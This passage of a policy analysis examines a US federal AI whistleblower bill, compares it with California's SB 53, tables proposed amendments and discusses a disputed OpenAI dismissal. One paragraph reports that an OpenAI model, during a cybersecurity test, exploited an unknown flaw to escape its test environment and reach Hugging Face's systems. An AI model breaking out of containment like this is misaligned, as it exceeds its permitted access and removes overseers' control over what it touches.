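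The double burden is probably lighter than they suggest. The bill asks only for a reasonable belief, so an employee would not have to prove that her company's response was inadequate, and a memo that changed nothing would not be much of an obstacle. But in deciding whether to speak, she would still have to judge that response as well as the danger, often without knowing what senior managers had done. If the phrase were deleted, she would have to judge only the danger.

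Sayidali and colleagues describe a case in which the wording could matter. In 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an OpenAI model used a previously unknown flaw to break out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. They ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen this and told the government. Existing law gives no clear answer. Under the bill, she could have described a specific danger, and she would have had a good case if managers had ignored her. But if they had added one more safeguard she thought was too weak, OpenAI could have argued that it had responded appropriately.

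Gitau and colleagues propose several smaller changes, most of them with a precedent in another law.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect reports that a company broke a state's AI law | States have passed more AI rules than Congress | Federal courts would have to interpret many different state laws |
| Protect people who refuse an illegal order or help a colleague report | The bill protects the person who reports and those who assist an official investigation | Few, since federal employees already have this protection |
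| Presume retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report | Workers rarely have direct evidence of a manager's motive | An employee who expects to be fired could make a report first |
| Forbid retaliation that uses a worker's immigration status | Someone on a work visa may have to leave the country after losing the job | Part of it may already fall under the ban on discrimination |
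| Allow court orders once there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation | A case can take years while the worker has no job | A company might have to keep someone it no longer trusts |
| Protect public disclosure if other channels fail or the danger is imminent | Officials may ignore a warning | Publication could spread dangerous information or trade secrets |

The last proposal would restore much of the open letter's fourth principle and revive Joshua Achiam's objection that employees would decide for themselves when to publish a laboratory's secrets. The bill already struggles to get a hearing and may do better without that dispute. The ban on retaliation through immigration status and the sentence on equity would be much easier to add, because they change how a company may punish someone without changing what that person may reveal.

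### The case against the bill

Opponents have said very little in public about this bill. It does not protect disclosures to competitors or the press, so it is less open to the AI companies' objection that broader whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets.

Fisher Phillips, a firm that advises employers, warned them in 2025 that the bill might require them to revise their NDA templates, reporting channels and training. It also advised them that a thorough and consistent personnel process would be among their best defences against a claim. This work seems modest for a large AI company, but it would matter more to the many ordinary employers that the bill also covers.

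An employer could raise a stronger objection, that the bill is too broad. If a supermarket's scheduling program cheated staff of overtime, a cashier who complained could perhaps bring an AI whistleblower claim and seek double back pay and a jury trial. Congress may not have meant a law about dangerous technology to cover a wage dispute that other laws already deal with. But narrowing the bill to the leading AI companies would leave out the hospitals, banks and arms manufacturers that use their models, where some of the most specific dangers will appear.

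Another argument is that existing law should have time to work. California had passed its own statute by the time Grassley and Coons turned to the defence bill.

### California's higher threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who warn of danger. Sayidali and colleagues point out that it protects safety warnings only if they concern a "catastrophic" risk, defined as one that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

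| | Federal bill (S. 1792) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In committee when last recorded | In force |
| Who has protection | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer in commerce | Employees of advanced AI developers whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks |
| Dangers a worker may report | A substantial and specific danger that has not received an appropriate response | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
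| Violations a worker may report | Any federal law broken in connection with AI | The rules in SB 53 itself |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | Not required | Required at the largest developers |

Suppose a tester finds that a model can help someone poison a small town's water, and she expects an attack to kill about 20 people. That is a substantial and specific danger by any ordinary reading, but it falls below California's threshold. The threshold is also poorly suited to harms such as a chatbot encouraging vulnerable teenagers to hurt themselves, which might cause many separate deaths over several years but no single catastrophe.

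The list of protected employees is also short. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics of the AI industry had asked for. An engineer outside the safety teams who came across a dangerous test result would probably not qualify.

SB 53 does more for whistleblowers indirectly, by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that skips its own published tests may now be breaking state law. California's general whistleblower law could then protect any employee who reports this, not only safety staff. The tester in Jacob Hilton's 2024 example, who saw OpenAI rush its published tests, might have a violation to report today.

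The federal bill does not cover violations of state law, so it would protect the same report only if the rushed tests also revealed a danger or broke a federal law. Gitau and colleagues want to add state-law violations for this reason. The omission would do limited harm to employees in California, which has its own protection, but more to an employee of the same company in a state that has none. The two laws would therefore work best together, so any federal law that overrides California's deserves close scrutiny.

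### The dismissal of an OpenAI safety executive

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior executive who worked on safety. Sayidali and colleagues write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and that the reason was "sexual discrimination against a male employee". She denies discriminating against anyone.

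The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The company may have used a pretext to dismiss a critic, or it may have dismissed her for genuine misconduct, which raising safety concerns would not excuse. Both explanations are consistent with her dismissal coming a few weeks after she objected to the launch. Because the dispute is unresolved, the case is weak evidence for the pattern that Sayidali and colleagues describe as beginning with Kokotajlo.

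The dispute shows how a whistleblower law would change who has to prove what. If the executive brought a retaliation claim under the federal bill, she would need to have reasonably believed that the launch posed a substantial and specific danger that the company was not handling properly, or that it would break federal law. An objection to her supervisor would be enough to qualify for protection. She would then have to show that the objection contributed to her dismissal. OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her for the alleged discrimination anyway. It would need to produce evidence of the complaint, the investigation and how it treated similar cases. Under the 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose, she would not have to show that the objection contributed to her dismissal, because a few weeks is well within that period.

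None of this was available to her in January 2026. SB 53 had just taken effect, but harm to individual children probably would not meet its definition of a catastrophic risk. California's general law could have helped her if she had reported a suspected violation, but it is unclear from the published account whether she did.

Sayidali and colleagues think the difficulty of proving retaliation discourages everyone still at the company, whatever the truth of this case. Employees who saw an executive object and then lose her job could not know whether she had deserved it. If OpenAI's account is accurate, an open hearing of the evidence would have helped the company too.

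### The end of the 119th Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. That includes S. 1792, its House companion H.R. 3460, and the Senate defence bill with any pending amendments. The Great American AI Act would also have to be introduced in the next Congress, whether or not it had been introduced in this one.

In early December 2026 the proposal had less than a month left. For Grassley's bill to pass on its own, the committee, the full Senate and the House would all have to act within a few weeks on a text that had not advanced since May 2025. The defence bill was the more realistic route, because Congress normally finishes it in December. If the final version leaves out the whistleblower text, Grassley and his cosponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it will get a new number and go back to committee,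 though they could correct the wording first.
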